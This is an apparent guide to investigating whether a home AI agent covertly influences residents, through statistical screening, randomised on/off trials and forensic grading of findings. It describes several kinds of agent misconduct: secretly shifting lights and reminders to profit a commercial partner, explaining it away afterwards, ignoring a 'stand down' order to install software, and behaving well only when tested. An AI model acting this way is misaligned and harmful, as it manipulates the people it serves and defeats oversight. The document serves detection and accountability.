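The first agent took the slower road 12 times, six towards the shop and six away from it. These look like ordinary errors. The second agent took the slower road 32 times and passed the shop on 30 of those trips.

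Even this has innocent explanations. The household's mandate allows up to five extra minutes to save fuel, so the investigator should check whether the 30 trips did save any, and whether tolls or a fuel stop explain the ones that didn't. The investigator can also compare trips made when the shop was open with trips made when it was shut. If the partner pays for visits, an agent that steers for money would have less reason to detour when the shop is shut, because the detour would earn nothing.

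The operator's list may be incomplete or give false times. An investigator can follow Dash and colleagues' example and request the same trip from an independent planner at the same moment, because traffic will have changed an hour later. Times from two planners will often differ by a minute, so it makes sense to count only larger gaps.

Trips are also less independent than the formula assumes. A month of roadworks in the town centre could send 20 commutes in a row along the ring road for one reason unrelated to the shop. The investigator should compare trips from the same weeks, or count all the trips affected by one period of roadworks as a single observation.

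### Checking alarms, meals and reminders

A schedule is harder to audit than a route because no measure like travel time can rank the possible times for dinner. Auditors have to use the household's stated preferences in place of the ranked list. Residents should write these preferences down before they see any results. Past behaviour is a poor substitute because the agent may already have shaped it.

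| Item | Stated preference | Who might gain from a change | The change to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday alarm | 7:00, up to ten minutes earlier for traffic | A utility that pays for lower demand after 7:00 | Early alarms on days with light traffic |
| Reminder to start cooking | 18:15, give or take ten minutes | An operator that earns commission on takeaways | Late reminders on evenings with an offer |
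| Reminder to reorder coffee | When a week's supply is left | A shop that wants larger or more frequent orders | Reminders with two weeks' supply left |

Suppose the investigator has records of the cooking reminder from 40 weekday evenings. The reminder came at 18:19 on average on the 20 evenings without a takeaway offer, and at 18:34 on the 20 with one. The later time is outside the household's limits and leaves less time to cook. If reminders normally vary with a standard deviation of 12 minutes, a 15-minute difference between two groups of 20 would very rarely occur by chance (z is about 4).

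The offers may happen to fall on Thursdays and Fridays, when someone gets home late. The investigator should compare evenings with the same weekday and last appointment. A stronger test is to give a scripted household a copy of the real calendar and run each evening many times, with and without the offer. If the reminder moves when only the offer changes, the late meetings don't explain the move.

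Schedules contain many items, and almost any change suits somebody. Three items and three possible beneficiaries make nine pairings. If each pairing is tested at the usual 5% significance threshold and the tests are independent, an honest agent has a 37% chance of appearing to favour somebody. The investigator should therefore choose one or two pairings in advance, based on a contract or a published partnership, and use data from new evenings to test anything else that looks suspicious.

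## Using controlled comparisons to measure influence

If the agent sends cooking reminders later on evenings with a takeaway offer, it is treating those evenings differently, but that doesn't show that the family orders more takeaways as a result. An investigator would also need to know what the family would have done on the same evenings with an ordinary reminder. The logs can't show this because they only record what the family did after the late reminder.

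Comparing evenings when the agent changed the room with evenings when it didn't is unreliable if the agent chose which evenings to change. Suppose it cools the living room mainly on weeknights, and the family goes to bed earlier on those nights. They could be going to bed earlier because they have work in the morning, not because the room is cooler.

Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin flip determines which evenings the agent may change, then weeknights, colds, late films and everything else that affects bedtimes will be about equally common in both groups of evenings, even if nobody thought to record them. Chance will still leave some difference between the groups, but an investigator can calculate how large it is likely to be.

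### Fifteen thousand thermostats in Oregon

Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017) describes one of the best-documented trials of small, automatic changes in homes. Energy Trust, which funds energy-saving programmes, paid the thermostat maker Nest for each customer who joined a programme called Seasonal Savings. Over three weeks, the software made small changes to a thermostat's schedule, usually averaging less than 1.5°F (0.8°C). The theory was that people would not perceive them.

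Customers had to accept an invitation on the thermostat to join Seasonal Savings, and they could override any change or leave, so it wasn't covert influence. But the evaluators, the consultancies Apex Analytics and Demand Side Analytics, had to measure a small effect that people might not notice, and detecting covert influence poses the same problem.

Nest couldn't force anyone to take part, so it randomly chose who got the offer. In the winter of 2016–17, 9,144 thermostats with usable data were in the offer group and 6,024 in the control group. Some in the offer group turned out not to qualify, mostly because they were offline or had no heating schedule. Of the customers who received the offer, 78% accepted.

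The evaluators compared the whole offer group, including those who refused, with the whole control group. Comparing only those who accepted with everyone else would have been a mistake, because people who accept an energy-saving offer may already be more careful with their heating. The table shows the average hours of heating per day.

| Period | Control group | Offer group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 8 December | 2.73 | 2.70 |
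| After 8 December | 3.63 | 3.48 |
| Change | +0.90 | +0.78 |

Heating ran longer in both groups because the weather got colder. Daily running time rose by 47 minutes in the offer group and 54 minutes in the control group, so the offer saved about seven minutes a day, or 3.3%. Someone who had only the offer group's logs might have concluded that the energy-saving feature increased heating.

Only 73% of the offer group used the feature. Dividing 3.3% by 0.73 gives a saving of about 4.5% for each participating thermostat, assuming the offer changed nothing in the other homes. Using a statistical model that also accounted for the weather, the evaluators estimated the saving at 4.75%, give or take 0.95 percentage points. All seven versions of the model they tried gave results between 4.2% and 4.9%.

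Nest had recorded the heating data and done the first analysis, and it had a financial interest in the result, so the evaluators also checked the gas bills of 571 homes whose owners had given their addresses in a survey. The bills also showed savings, with wide margins of error that included the main estimate. An investigator who suspects an operator should look for a similar measure that the operator doesn't control.

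The summer trial was less successful. Nest reported a 2.40% reduction in cooling, but the evaluators found 0.81%. Nest had averaged two estimates, 0.9% based on how long air conditioners ran and 3.9% based on the change in thermostat settings and an assumed saving per degree. The evaluators used only the running time, because many people in Oregon's mild climate use air conditioning only occasionally. They also corrected the participation rate. Their estimate had a margin of error of more than three percentage points either way, so the true effect could easily have been zero.

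The trial provides less evidence about people's behaviour than its size suggests, because heating time mostly reflects what the thermostat did. Residents only had to leave the new settings alone, and they largely did. Among participants, the scheduled winter temperature fell by 0.83°F (0.46°C) and the actual setting by 0.69°F (0.38°C), so manual changes and an automatic "away" mode cancelled about a sixth of the reduction. The difference between the groups lasted until the end of May, but the evaluation didn't cover the following winter. It also didn't measure whether anyone went to bed earlier or ordered more hot food.

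### What the participants noticed

The changes were more noticeable than Nest intended. In the winter survey, 55% of respondents said they had noticed a change in temperature, and 58% had overridden at least some of the new settings. A third found their homes less comfortable. The summer results were similar.

These figures are weak evidence of how often people notice such changes. Fewer than 5% of the winter participants who received the survey completed it. About a fifth of those who did complete it didn't remember turning the feature on, and the evaluators left them out of the questions about noticing. Everyone who answered those questions knew that the thermostat had been making changes.

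The survey also didn't ask the control group whether the temperature had changed. Some of them would probably have said yes, just as some students in untreated rooms in Delaware thought they had been part of the study. A household's suspicions are easier to interpret if someone asks the same questions of similar households that don't have the agent.

Even so, actual temperature settings stayed lower in the offer group all winter, so the change worked on average despite people noticing it and sometimes resisting it.

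### When everyone gets the feature

Later trials of Seasonal Savings were much larger. Google Nest (2024) summarises 33 cooling and 24 heating trials from 2017 to 2020, involving 1.9 million thermostats in 11 American states. The average saving was 3.3% for cooling and 4.1% for heating. The heating figure excludes one trial in mild Southern California with an unusually high saving of 11.7%.

In the summer of 2020, Google began offering the feature to all customers. Google Nest says that trials lasting a full season are "no longer an option" because anyone can enrol. Millions of people now accept the offer each season, but there is no longer a random group of homes that doesn't receive it.

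Comparing customers who enrol with those who don't can mislead, because the two groups may already differ. According to Google Nest, smart thermostat buyers tend to be younger and wealthier than other households, and are more likely to have a baby, build an extension or buy an electric car, all of which raise energy use. It says some evaluations have wrongly attributed that increase to the thermostat. Google has a commercial reason to dismiss evaluations that found low savings, but the bias is real, and it could also make an agent that steers its users look harmless.

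An operator can launch a feature and still keep a control group, for example by withholding the feature from a random 1% of homes or delaying it by a month in some homes. If an operator says it can't measure its agent's effect because every customer has the agent, a regulator can ask why it didn't keep a control group.

The current version of the feature changes the schedule by a fraction of a degree each day, for a total of about 1°C, according to Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings*. That is close to the drift in the cumulative-sum example. The thermostat shows an icon while the feature is adjusting temperatures, and residents can look up which temperatures it changed. An agent could make the same changes without telling anyone.

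### A trial in one home

A single household can be its own control group if the agent has a free hand on some evenings and not on others. *Occupant Plugload Management for Demand Response in Commercial Buildings* (2020), a field experiment on office workers' electricity use, used each participant as their own control because people differ so much in their work and preferences. In a home, the trial could run as follows:

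1. Write down the question, one outcome and an end date. For the cooler living room, the outcome might be the time when the last bedroom light goes out.
2. Ask someone outside the household to draw the schedule. For each pair of consecutive Tuesdays, a coin decides which one is "on" and which is "off", and the same for every other weekday. Both groups then contain the same mix of days.
3. On "off" evenings, keep the heating at a temperature the residents have chosen in advance. On "on" evenings, let the agent decide.
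4. Leave every evening in its assigned group, even if someone changes the heating by hand. This follows the Oregon evaluators, who kept people who refused the offer in the offer group.
5. At the end, compare the average bedtimes.

In the "off" condition, the agent should lose only its discretion over the heating. If the household unplugs the agent completely, people also lose reminders and voice ordering, and might order fewer takeaways for that reason alone. *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (2012) makes a similar point about heating and cooling controllers. If one controller is also set to switch off at night, the savings from that setting will look like savings from its design.

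The trial should also cover the whole home. If the agent controlled only the living room, the study would not be a reliable comparison, because heat moves between rooms. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) shows that this heat transfer can make an energy-saving controller look better than it is. If the controller runs only interior rooms, which have no direct thermal contact with the outdoors, none of the apparent savings are real.

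If an operator offers a computer simulation of how the home would have run without the agent, the simulation's errors could easily be larger than the agent's effect. Even the best building models often mispredict energy use by 15% or more, according to *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024).

The investigator can analyse the results with a randomisation test. A computer redraws the schedule thousands of times by the same rules, leaving the recorded bedtimes unchanged, and each time calculates the difference in bedtime between "on" and "off" evenings. If fewer than 5% of the redrawn schedules produce a difference at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

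### Leaving gaps for carry-over

One evening can affect the next, which is called carry-over. A house that the agent cooled on Monday may still be cool on Tuesday, and someone who went to bed early on Monday may stay up later on Tuesday. When an effect lasts into the "off" evenings, the two groups of evenings look more alike, and the trial will usually underestimate the effect.

The usual remedy is to switch conditions less often. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) recommends making each period about as long as the carry-over lasts. If periods are much shorter, the effects of one distort the measurements in later ones, and if they are much longer, there are too few switches to compare.

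If the carry-over lasts about two days, a household could use weekly blocks that start on Saturday and leave the weekend out of the analysis. These blocks are longer than recommended, but each one contributes the same five weekdays. The household flips a coin to decide whether the first week in each pair is "on" or "off", and the second week is the opposite. *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2020) uses paired blocks like these, with a check for carry-over borrowed from crossover trials, in which each patient receives both treatments. If the measured effect depends on which treatment came first, the first block is probably still influencing the second.

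Gaps between test periods can't remove all carry-over. In Delaware, part of the effect remained two weeks after the thermostat resets stopped. If an agent's effect on a family's habits lasts that long, comparing alternating weeks will miss much of it.

### How many evenings it takes

The number of evenings needed depends on the size of the effect compared with the ordinary variation from one evening to the next. If d is the effect divided by the standard deviation, each group needs about this many evenings:

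> n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. The table assumes the family's bedtime has a standard deviation of 40 minutes.

| Effect (d) | Change in bedtime | Evenings in each group | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 minutes | 63 | About four months |
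| 0.3 | 12 minutes | 174 | Nearly a year |
| 0.1 | 4 minutes | 1,568 | More than eight years |

Suppose the family completes the four-month trial and goes to bed 20 minutes earlier on "on" evenings. The 95% confidence interval is about 6 to 34 minutes, so the agent probably does affect bedtimes, but the effect could be trivial or quite disruptive. If the difference were only 5 minutes, the interval would run from 9 minutes later to 19 minutes earlier. That would rule out a one-hour effect but not a 15-minute one, so a finding of "no significant difference" should always include the interval.

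A heating trial can last only as long as the cold weather. Over a winter of 180 evenings, a household could reliably detect a change in bedtime of about 17 minutes. If the settings people choose normally vary by about half a degree, it could also detect a response like the one in the OECD thermostat experiment, where the chosen setting moved a quarter of a degree for each degree the default changed.

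Influence on purchases is much harder to detect. If the family orders takeaway on 20% of evenings, a comparison over the same winter would reliably detect an increase only if the rate rose to about 39% or more. Detecting an increase to 22% would take about 13,000 evenings, or 36 years.

These calculations treat each evening as a separate piece of information. This is reasonable when a coin flip decides each evening separately, but not for weekly blocks, because consecutive evenings tend to be alike. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) shows that extra observations within a block add less precision as the correlation between them grows. If each bedtime has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the five weekdays in a block provide about as much information as two independent evenings. Detecting a 20-minute effect would then take about 56 weeks instead of 18.

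Many published trials of heating controls are far shorter than this. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* reviews 12 trials, of which only five lasted more than two weeks, and the savings they reported ranged from 2% to 50%.

An investigator can therefore use one home to detect an agent's strong effect on something that happens every day, but has to pool homes to detect the shifts of one or two percentage points that government nudge trials typically found. About 75 homes like this one, each with a separately drawn schedule, would provide the 13,000 evenings needed in a single winter. The investigator would need more homes if the agent affected some families much more than others.

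When a study includes many homes, an investigator can also make the groups more alike before each switch. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) found that, in a simulation with carry-over, balancing groups within blocks on their previous outcomes gave more accurate estimates than simple random assignment.

A pooled trial estimates an average effect, so it could show that an agent increases takeaway orders across its customers without showing that it influenced any particular family. The average may be all a regulator needs, but a resident who wants to know whether the agent influenced their own household may not be able to find out.

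### Using the choices the agent almost made

An investigator may be able to estimate an effect without running a trial if the agent already chooses partly at random, as language models often do. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each of these choices as a tiny experiment on one person. For this method, the log must also include an option that the agent could have chosen but didn't, and how likely that option was compared with the one it chose.

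Suppose the agent sometimes dims the living-room light to 40% brightness and sometimes uses the resident's setting of 55%. It dims the light more often on evenings when it expects the household to rent a film anyway. Suppose also that dimming has no effect on rentals.

| Type of evening | Dimmed to 40% | Left at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Film likely (agent dims 80% of the time) | 32 rentals on 80 evenings | 8 rentals on 20 evenings |
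| Film unlikely (agent dims 20% of the time) | 2 rentals on 20 evenings | 8 rentals on 80 evenings |
| Simple rental rate | 34% | 16% |
| Weighted rental rate | 25% | 25% |

In the simple rates, dimming appears to more than double rentals. The weighted rates correct for the agent's habits by counting each evening as 1 divided by the probability of the choice the agent made. A dimmed evening counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 evenings, when a film was likely, and as 1/0.2, or 5 evenings, when a film was unlikely. With these weights, the apparent effect disappears. The investigator doesn't need to know why a film was likely on some evenings, because the recorded probabilities already reflect whatever the agent took into account.

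If the log has no probabilities, an investigator can estimate the weight by replaying the decision until the agent's actual choice has come up a fixed number of times, say five. If this takes 25 runs, the estimated weight is 25 divided by 5, or 5. On average, this procedure gives exactly the right weight. The replays must use the same model version, instructions and sampling settings as the original decision.

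The replays can also be checked against the agent's actual behavior. Among evenings when the agent dims the light in 70% of replays, it should actually have dimmed the light on about 70%. A large mismatch means the replays don't accurately reproduce what the agent was doing.

The method fails if the agent picks its second option by a fixed rule instead of at random. It also offers little basis for comparison when the agent almost always makes the same choice, and Athey and colleagues recommend dropping such cases. If the agent usually turns down the music when it dims the light, the method estimates their combined effect. Their evidence is proofs and a worked mathematical example, with no data from real users.

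In a home, the same few people also face the agent's choices every night, and the probabilities don't remove carry-over from one evening to the next. The method still needs as much data as a trial would to detect a small effect, but its main advantage is that the data may already exist.

### What causal audits of recommender systems measure

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs or products people see. Most measures for auditing them only describe what happens under the current system, such as how varied the recommendations are. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) say in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* that a causal measure has to specify what the auditor changes, what outcome they observe, and how to turn that outcome into a number.

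The same three choices work for a home agent:

| What the auditor changes | What the auditor observes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings | The residents' bedtimes or orders | Whether the agent influences the residents |
| The residents' responses | The agent's later settings | Whether the residents can influence the agent |
| Other customers' behaviour | The agent's settings in this home | Whether outsiders can influence the agent |

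The on/off trial answers the first of these questions. Sharma and colleagues focus on the other two, which they consider neglected. They use "reachability" for how far people can change their own recommendations by changing their ratings, and "stability" for how little other users' ratings affect those recommendations. In their experiments, a standard recommender gave users better reachability than one based on a recurrent neural network but was less stable.

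A household could test something like reachability by raising the heating to 21°C at 20:45 every evening for two weeks. If the agent is trying to keep the residents comfortable, it should soon stop lowering the temperature. If it doesn't stop, the residents have little control over it, but a rigid savings rule would produce the same result. An agent could respond to every correction and still influence people through changes they don't notice, so this test can't replace the trial.

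### How a trial can mislead

Knowing the schedule may change how residents behave. For example, someone who suspects the agent might stay up late on "on" evenings to defy it. The residents should agree to the trial but not know which evenings are "on" until it ends. They may still guess from the temperature, so the investigator can ask them each morning to write down whether they think the previous evening was "on" or "off". If they are right much more than half the time, their expectations could explain some of the result.

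Checking the results repeatedly during a trial also makes a false positive more likely. Someone who tests the data ten times, and stops as soon as the difference is significant, has about a 19% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* warns against repeating the analysis as data arrive without correcting for it. The simplest protection is to analyse the data once, on the end date chosen at the start.

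The choice of outcome measure can also determine the result. In the Oregon summer trial, combining two reasonable measures produced an estimate three times as large as using only one. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* recommends specifying the main statistic and the expected length of any carry-over in advance.

The agent may also behave differently during the trial if it reads about the trial in a shared calendar, or if the operator notices that the household keeps switching off the agent's discretion. The household can make the trial harder to recognise by letting the agent send its usual commands every evening and having separate software replace them with the fixed setting on "off" evenings. The agent could still detect this if it reads the room's temperature afterwards.

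The investigator should therefore compare the agent's choices on "on" evenings with its choices before the trial. If it cooled the living room on 60% of evenings in October but on only 10% of "on" evenings in November, a finding of no effect in November is very weak evidence about October, and the abrupt change would need an explanation. Where the older log includes alternatives and their probabilities, the investigator can analyse the October choices directly, since the agent made them before anyone had planned a test.

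## Moving from an alert to a finding and a response

Suppose the imaginary household's agent starts dimming the kitchen and living-room lights each evening. In the first week of September it dims them at 20:10. Each week it dims them ten minutes earlier, and by the last week of October it dims them at 19:00, when someone is starting to cook. The family orders five takeaways in the first four weeks and eleven in the last four. A cumulative sum that tracks the dimming time raises an alert.

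This case is invented. Most alerts of this kind would probably be false, though a resident who already distrusts the agent may see the alert as proof of covert influence.

### How likely the alert is to be right

Suppose agents covertly influence 1 home in 1,000, and a screening test catches 95% of those homes and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 100,000 homes, it would flag 95 of the 100 affected homes and 1,998 of the 99,900 unaffected ones. About 4.5% of alerts would therefore be correct.

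People tend to guess a figure near 95% because they overlook how rare the problem is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than 1 in 100,000 innocent records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

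More tests can raise the probability that a home is affected. In the table below, the second test catches 80% of affected homes and wrongly flags 5% of unaffected ones. The third has a likelihood ratio of 10, meaning its result is ten times as probable in an affected home as in an unaffected one. A test that flags 50% of affected homes and 5% of unaffected ones would have this ratio.

| Stage | Affected homes still flagged | Unaffected homes still flagged | Chance that a flagged home is affected |
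|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Screen | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Second test | 76 | About 100 | 43% |
| Third test | 38 | About 5 | 88% |

The second test has a likelihood ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%), yet a home that fails it is still more likely to be unaffected than affected. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns against confusing a likelihood ratio with the probability that an account is true. An expert can say how much more probable the evidence is under one account than under another, but how likely either account is to be true also depends on the other evidence.

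Nobody knows how common covert influence is, so the 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, the same three results would leave a 43% chance that the home was affected. If it were 1 in 100, the chance would be about 99%.

The investigator should also check what a supplier means by "2% false alarms". *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found researchers using "false alarm rate" for the share of normal cases flagged, the share of alarms that were false, and the share of attacks missed. If 2% were the share of alarms that were false, 98% of alarms would be correct.

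### Why a second look at the same log adds little

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that an unaffected home that fails one test is no more likely than other unaffected homes to fail the next. Two tests that read the same lighting log aren't independent. If the hub's clock is wrong, or the family has started eating earlier, both may flag the same innocent pattern.

In medical testing, people who get one false positive can be much more likely to get another. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for a bowel cancer test that patients took twice. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 (about 10%) tested positive the first time. If the two results had been independent, about 10% of those 129 would have tested positive again, but 63 (49%) did.

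If the second test of the homes repeated 49% of the screen's false alarms, the two tests together would still flag about 980 unaffected homes along with the 76 affected ones. A flagged home would then have a 7% chance of being affected, not 43%. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on how laboratories report honey tests, offers a cautious rule for this situation, which is to count only one of two strongly correlated findings.

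The investigator in the lighting case therefore needs evidence from outside the lighting log. Two good sources are a test account away from the home and a trial that randomly switches off the agent's control of the lights.

### Who or what dimmed the lights

The log attributes the dimming to the agent's account on 52 of the 56 evenings and to a wall switch on the other four. Jenkins and colleagues warn that human and agent activity can be hard to tell apart in system logs, so the investigator looks for a second record.

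The home's network traffic may help show whether a phone or the agent triggered a change. *PingPong* (2019) describes software that recognises device events from patterns in their traffic. The paper also compares the patterns when a phone in the home, a phone elsewhere and an automation service trigger the same device. The investigator can dim the lights once by phone and once through the agent, record the traffic each time, and see which pattern the traffic from the evening changes resembles.

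The next step is to check the mandate, which requires the agent to provide "enough light for what people are doing" and to mention any new routine. Dim lights are suitable at 20:10, when people are watching television, but not at 19:00, when someone is chopping onions. Nobody received a message about the change.

### Ruling out other explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the investigator finds |
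|---|---|---|
| Season | Dimming follows sunset, so it jumps an hour earlier by the clock when summer time ends in late October | It moved by its usual ten minutes that week |
| Software update | A single change on the day of the update | Seven equal weekly steps, with one update in the middle |
| Another resident | A request, stored routine or change of settings | None, and each adult, asked alone, denies requesting it |
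| Utility programme | Changes when demand for electricity is high, usually with a notice | The household never enrolled in one |
| Help with sleep | Dimming that depends on bedtimes | The agent gives this as its reason |

The rise in takeaways needs its own check, since a broken oven or a new job could explain it. The oven works and nobody's hours have changed. The family ordered six takeaways in the same four weeks a year earlier, so autumn alone probably doesn't account for this year's eleven.

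An alert could plausibly come from an agent trying to help the user sleep. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (Rezaee and Boccagno, 2026) describes an AI agent that reviewed 30 days of one researcher's sleep and behaviour data on each run and could adjust reminders in Home Assistant. In eight runs over a week, it made one change, adding a reminder to take an afternoon walk after it found that shorter sleep went with fewer steps. The researchers note that such a system could also adjust smart lights.

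Their agent saved a record of every run, including those in which it changed nothing. Each record listed the data the agent had reviewed, any missing data, the pattern it had considered and its decision. With a similar record, the investigator could check whether the imaginary household's agent had looked at anyone's sleep data before dimming the lights, but that agent kept none. When asked, it says it was "helping the household wind down".

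An agent's explanation of its actions after the fact is weak evidence. Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, investigated a case in which an agent in a university laboratory installed software after being told not to. They reconstructed events mainly from logs, command history and messages, and treated the agent's account as self-report.

Their case also shows why an investigation should not stop at the first discovery. A routine review by a second AI agent found one unauthorised package. A forensic review days later found 107 unauthorised directories and a damaged registry that the first review had missed. The investigator in the lighting case therefore searches the agent's other channels and finds that it has been sending the cooking reminder 15 minutes late since September.

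### Looking for a beneficiary

The operator states on its website that it earns commission when customers order through a particular delivery company. This gives it a motive, but many companies never act on such motives. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that prompts someone to stand up. The agent may be protecting the person's health or satisfying an insurer, and the prompt is the same in both cases.

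The investigator sets up two scripted households with identical histories and simulated lights, one just inside the delivery company's area and one just outside it. Over 100 simulated evenings at each address, the agent dims the lights before 19:15 on 68 evenings inside the area and on nine outside it. If the agent were dimming the lights to help people sleep, it would have no reason to do so more often where a restaurant delivers.

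This result doesn't come from the family's log, so it can serve as the second test in the calculation. The chance that the home is affected is now about 43% under the assumed error rates.

### Switching off the lighting control

The last step is an on/off trial of the lighting control in the home, with 50 "on" and 50 "off" winter evenings in random order. The investigator fixes the cooking reminder at 18:15 throughout, so that it can't affect the comparison.

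The family orders takeaway on 21 of the 50 "on" evenings and 10 of the 50 "off" evenings. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 40. These results are about ten times as probable if the dimming raises orders from 20% to 35% of evenings as if it has no effect. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the chance that the home is affected rises to about 88%.

The investigator should state the assumed rise to 35%, because a different assumption would change the ratio. The 22-point estimate is also probably too high, since a trial this short can detect only a large difference. Most real households would finish the trial without a clear answer.

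### Four grades of conclusion

The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts to separate questions about where a trace came from, what someone did, and whether it was an offence, because evidence may be enough to answer one question but not the next. Findings about an agent need to be separated into similar levels.

| Grade | Evidence required | What the investigator can say | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
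| Unexplained change | A departure from the baseline that survives a check for recording errors | "The lights dimmed earlier each week, and we don't know why." | Saving records and investigating further |
| Unauthorised change | Proof that the agent made the change, and a mandate that excludes it | "The agent dimmed the lights while people were cooking, which nobody had permitted." | Correcting the setting, withdrawing the permission and asking the operator to explain |
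| Change that favours a beneficiary | An unauthorised change that follows an outside party's interest, with innocent explanations tested | "The agent dimmed the lights earlier where the operator could earn commission." | A formal complaint, a report to an authority and a check of other homes |
| Measured effect on behaviour | A controlled comparison whose interval excludes zero | "The dimming increased this family's takeaway orders, by somewhere between 4 and 40 points." | A finding of covert influence, and a claim for compensation where the law allows one |

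Before the trial, the household's case had reached the third grade, which would have supported a complaint about attempted influence. The trial raised it to the fourth. A measured effect doesn't always mean that an outsider benefited. If an agent secretly dimmed the lights to help its user sleep, and the user slept better, the investigator would report an unauthorised change with a measured effect and no outside beneficiary.

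The wording of a finding should claim no more than its grade supports. The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to choose neutral words, because a court may hear "gripped" and "throttled" very differently even when they describe the same act. "The agent dimmed the lights" is suitable at any grade, while "the company manipulated the family" also makes a claim about intent.

Investigators can rarely establish intent from household data. The same dimming could result from an operator's instruction, an aim the agent acquired in training, or text that the delivery company planted for the agent to read. Changing the family's habits and watching whether the agent adapts can reveal something about the agent's aims, but not what anyone at the company knew. The Forensic Science Regulator likewise leaves questions of dishonesty and recklessness to the court.

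In the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, establishing the cause took legal authority as well as measurements. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-governmental organisation, raised questions about emissions from the company's diesel cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the cause only after the agencies demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

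### What to do about it

If anyone in the home is in danger from another resident, safety planning comes before any of these steps.

1. **Keep the records.** Before changing anything, save the order history and trial schedule along with the logs and settings.

2. **Withdraw one permission at a time.** The family should remove the agent's access to the lights first and leave its other permissions alone for a few weeks. If it removed everything at once, it couldn't tell which channel had mattered. When the harm is serious, stopping it quickly matters more than finding out.

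3. **Set the lights by hand.** A fixed schedule on the lamps or the hub gives the family normal lighting without relying on the agent.

4. **Notify the operator.** The message should give dates, times and the grade of the finding. It should ask for the instructions then in force and any payment linked to takeaway orders.

5. **Notify the relevant authority.** A hidden commission is usually a matter for a consumer protection agency, and a refusal to hand over personal data is one for a data protection authority.

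6. **Repeat the test after a correction.** The family should restore the lighting permission only for the new test.

The family should withdraw the permission in the settings, because telling the agent to stop may not be enough. In the case Cuadros and Maiga studied, the agent acknowledged a message telling it to "stand down" but still installed the software six hours later. Nothing in the system enforced the refusal. Jenkins and colleagues add that withdrawn consent may not reach other agents already working on the same task, so the family should also check linked services and stored routines.

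A promised correction may not fix the problem. In January 2016 CARB rejected Volkswagen's plan to recall its 2-litre diesel cars, as the EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* records. The new test should also resemble ordinary use, because an operator could correct its agent's behaviour only in accounts that look like tests. Volkswagen's software turned the emissions controls fully on only when it detected an emissions test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Some of the repeat tests should therefore use real households and unannounced dates.

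### Who can establish what

| Party | What they can usually establish | What they usually need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | What they permitted, what changed at home and whether anyone told them | The operator's instructions and contracts |
| Advocate | Whether separate incidents form a pattern, and whether another person has access | Technical analysis of the devices |
| Product team | The instructions, model version and training score behind a change, and its average effect across customers | Independent checking, since the team works for a suspect |
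| Outside researcher | Whether the agent's choices change with one detail, and the average effect in volunteers' homes | The operator's reasons |
| Regulator | Contracts, internal messages and sometimes intent, through legal demands | A first sign that something is wrong |

Outsiders may not be able to find out whose agent is involved. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a tracing method in which an investigator plants randomly chosen markers in content the agent will read, notes the time, and asks AI companies to search their logs from around that time for the markers. Anyone who can reach the agent can plant the markers, but only the companies can search the logs. A household could use this method if an agent that nobody at home recognised were controlling its lights.

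### What a clean report must disclose

An investigation may also find nothing. The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes "I found none of the material", which is a fact about the search, from "None of the material was present", which may not be true. To be credible, a report that nothing was found therefore has to describe the search well enough for readers to judge what it could have missed.

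*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns audits of leading AI companies, asks for the scope, limitations, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. Other auditors with the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps. For a home agent, the essential items are the channels the investigator covered, the smallest effect the method could reliably detect, the period, and the access the operator gave. An invented example might read:

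> We examined lighting, heating and reminders in 40 volunteers' homes from 1 November to 28 February, switching the agent's control on and off at random each evening. We found no effect on takeaway orders. The smallest average rise we could reliably have detected was from 20% of evenings to about 23%. We did not examine routes or purchases. The operator gave us device logs but not its instructions or contracts. It paid for the study but did not choose the homes. These results apply only to the model version we tested and to the operator's commercial partners at that time.

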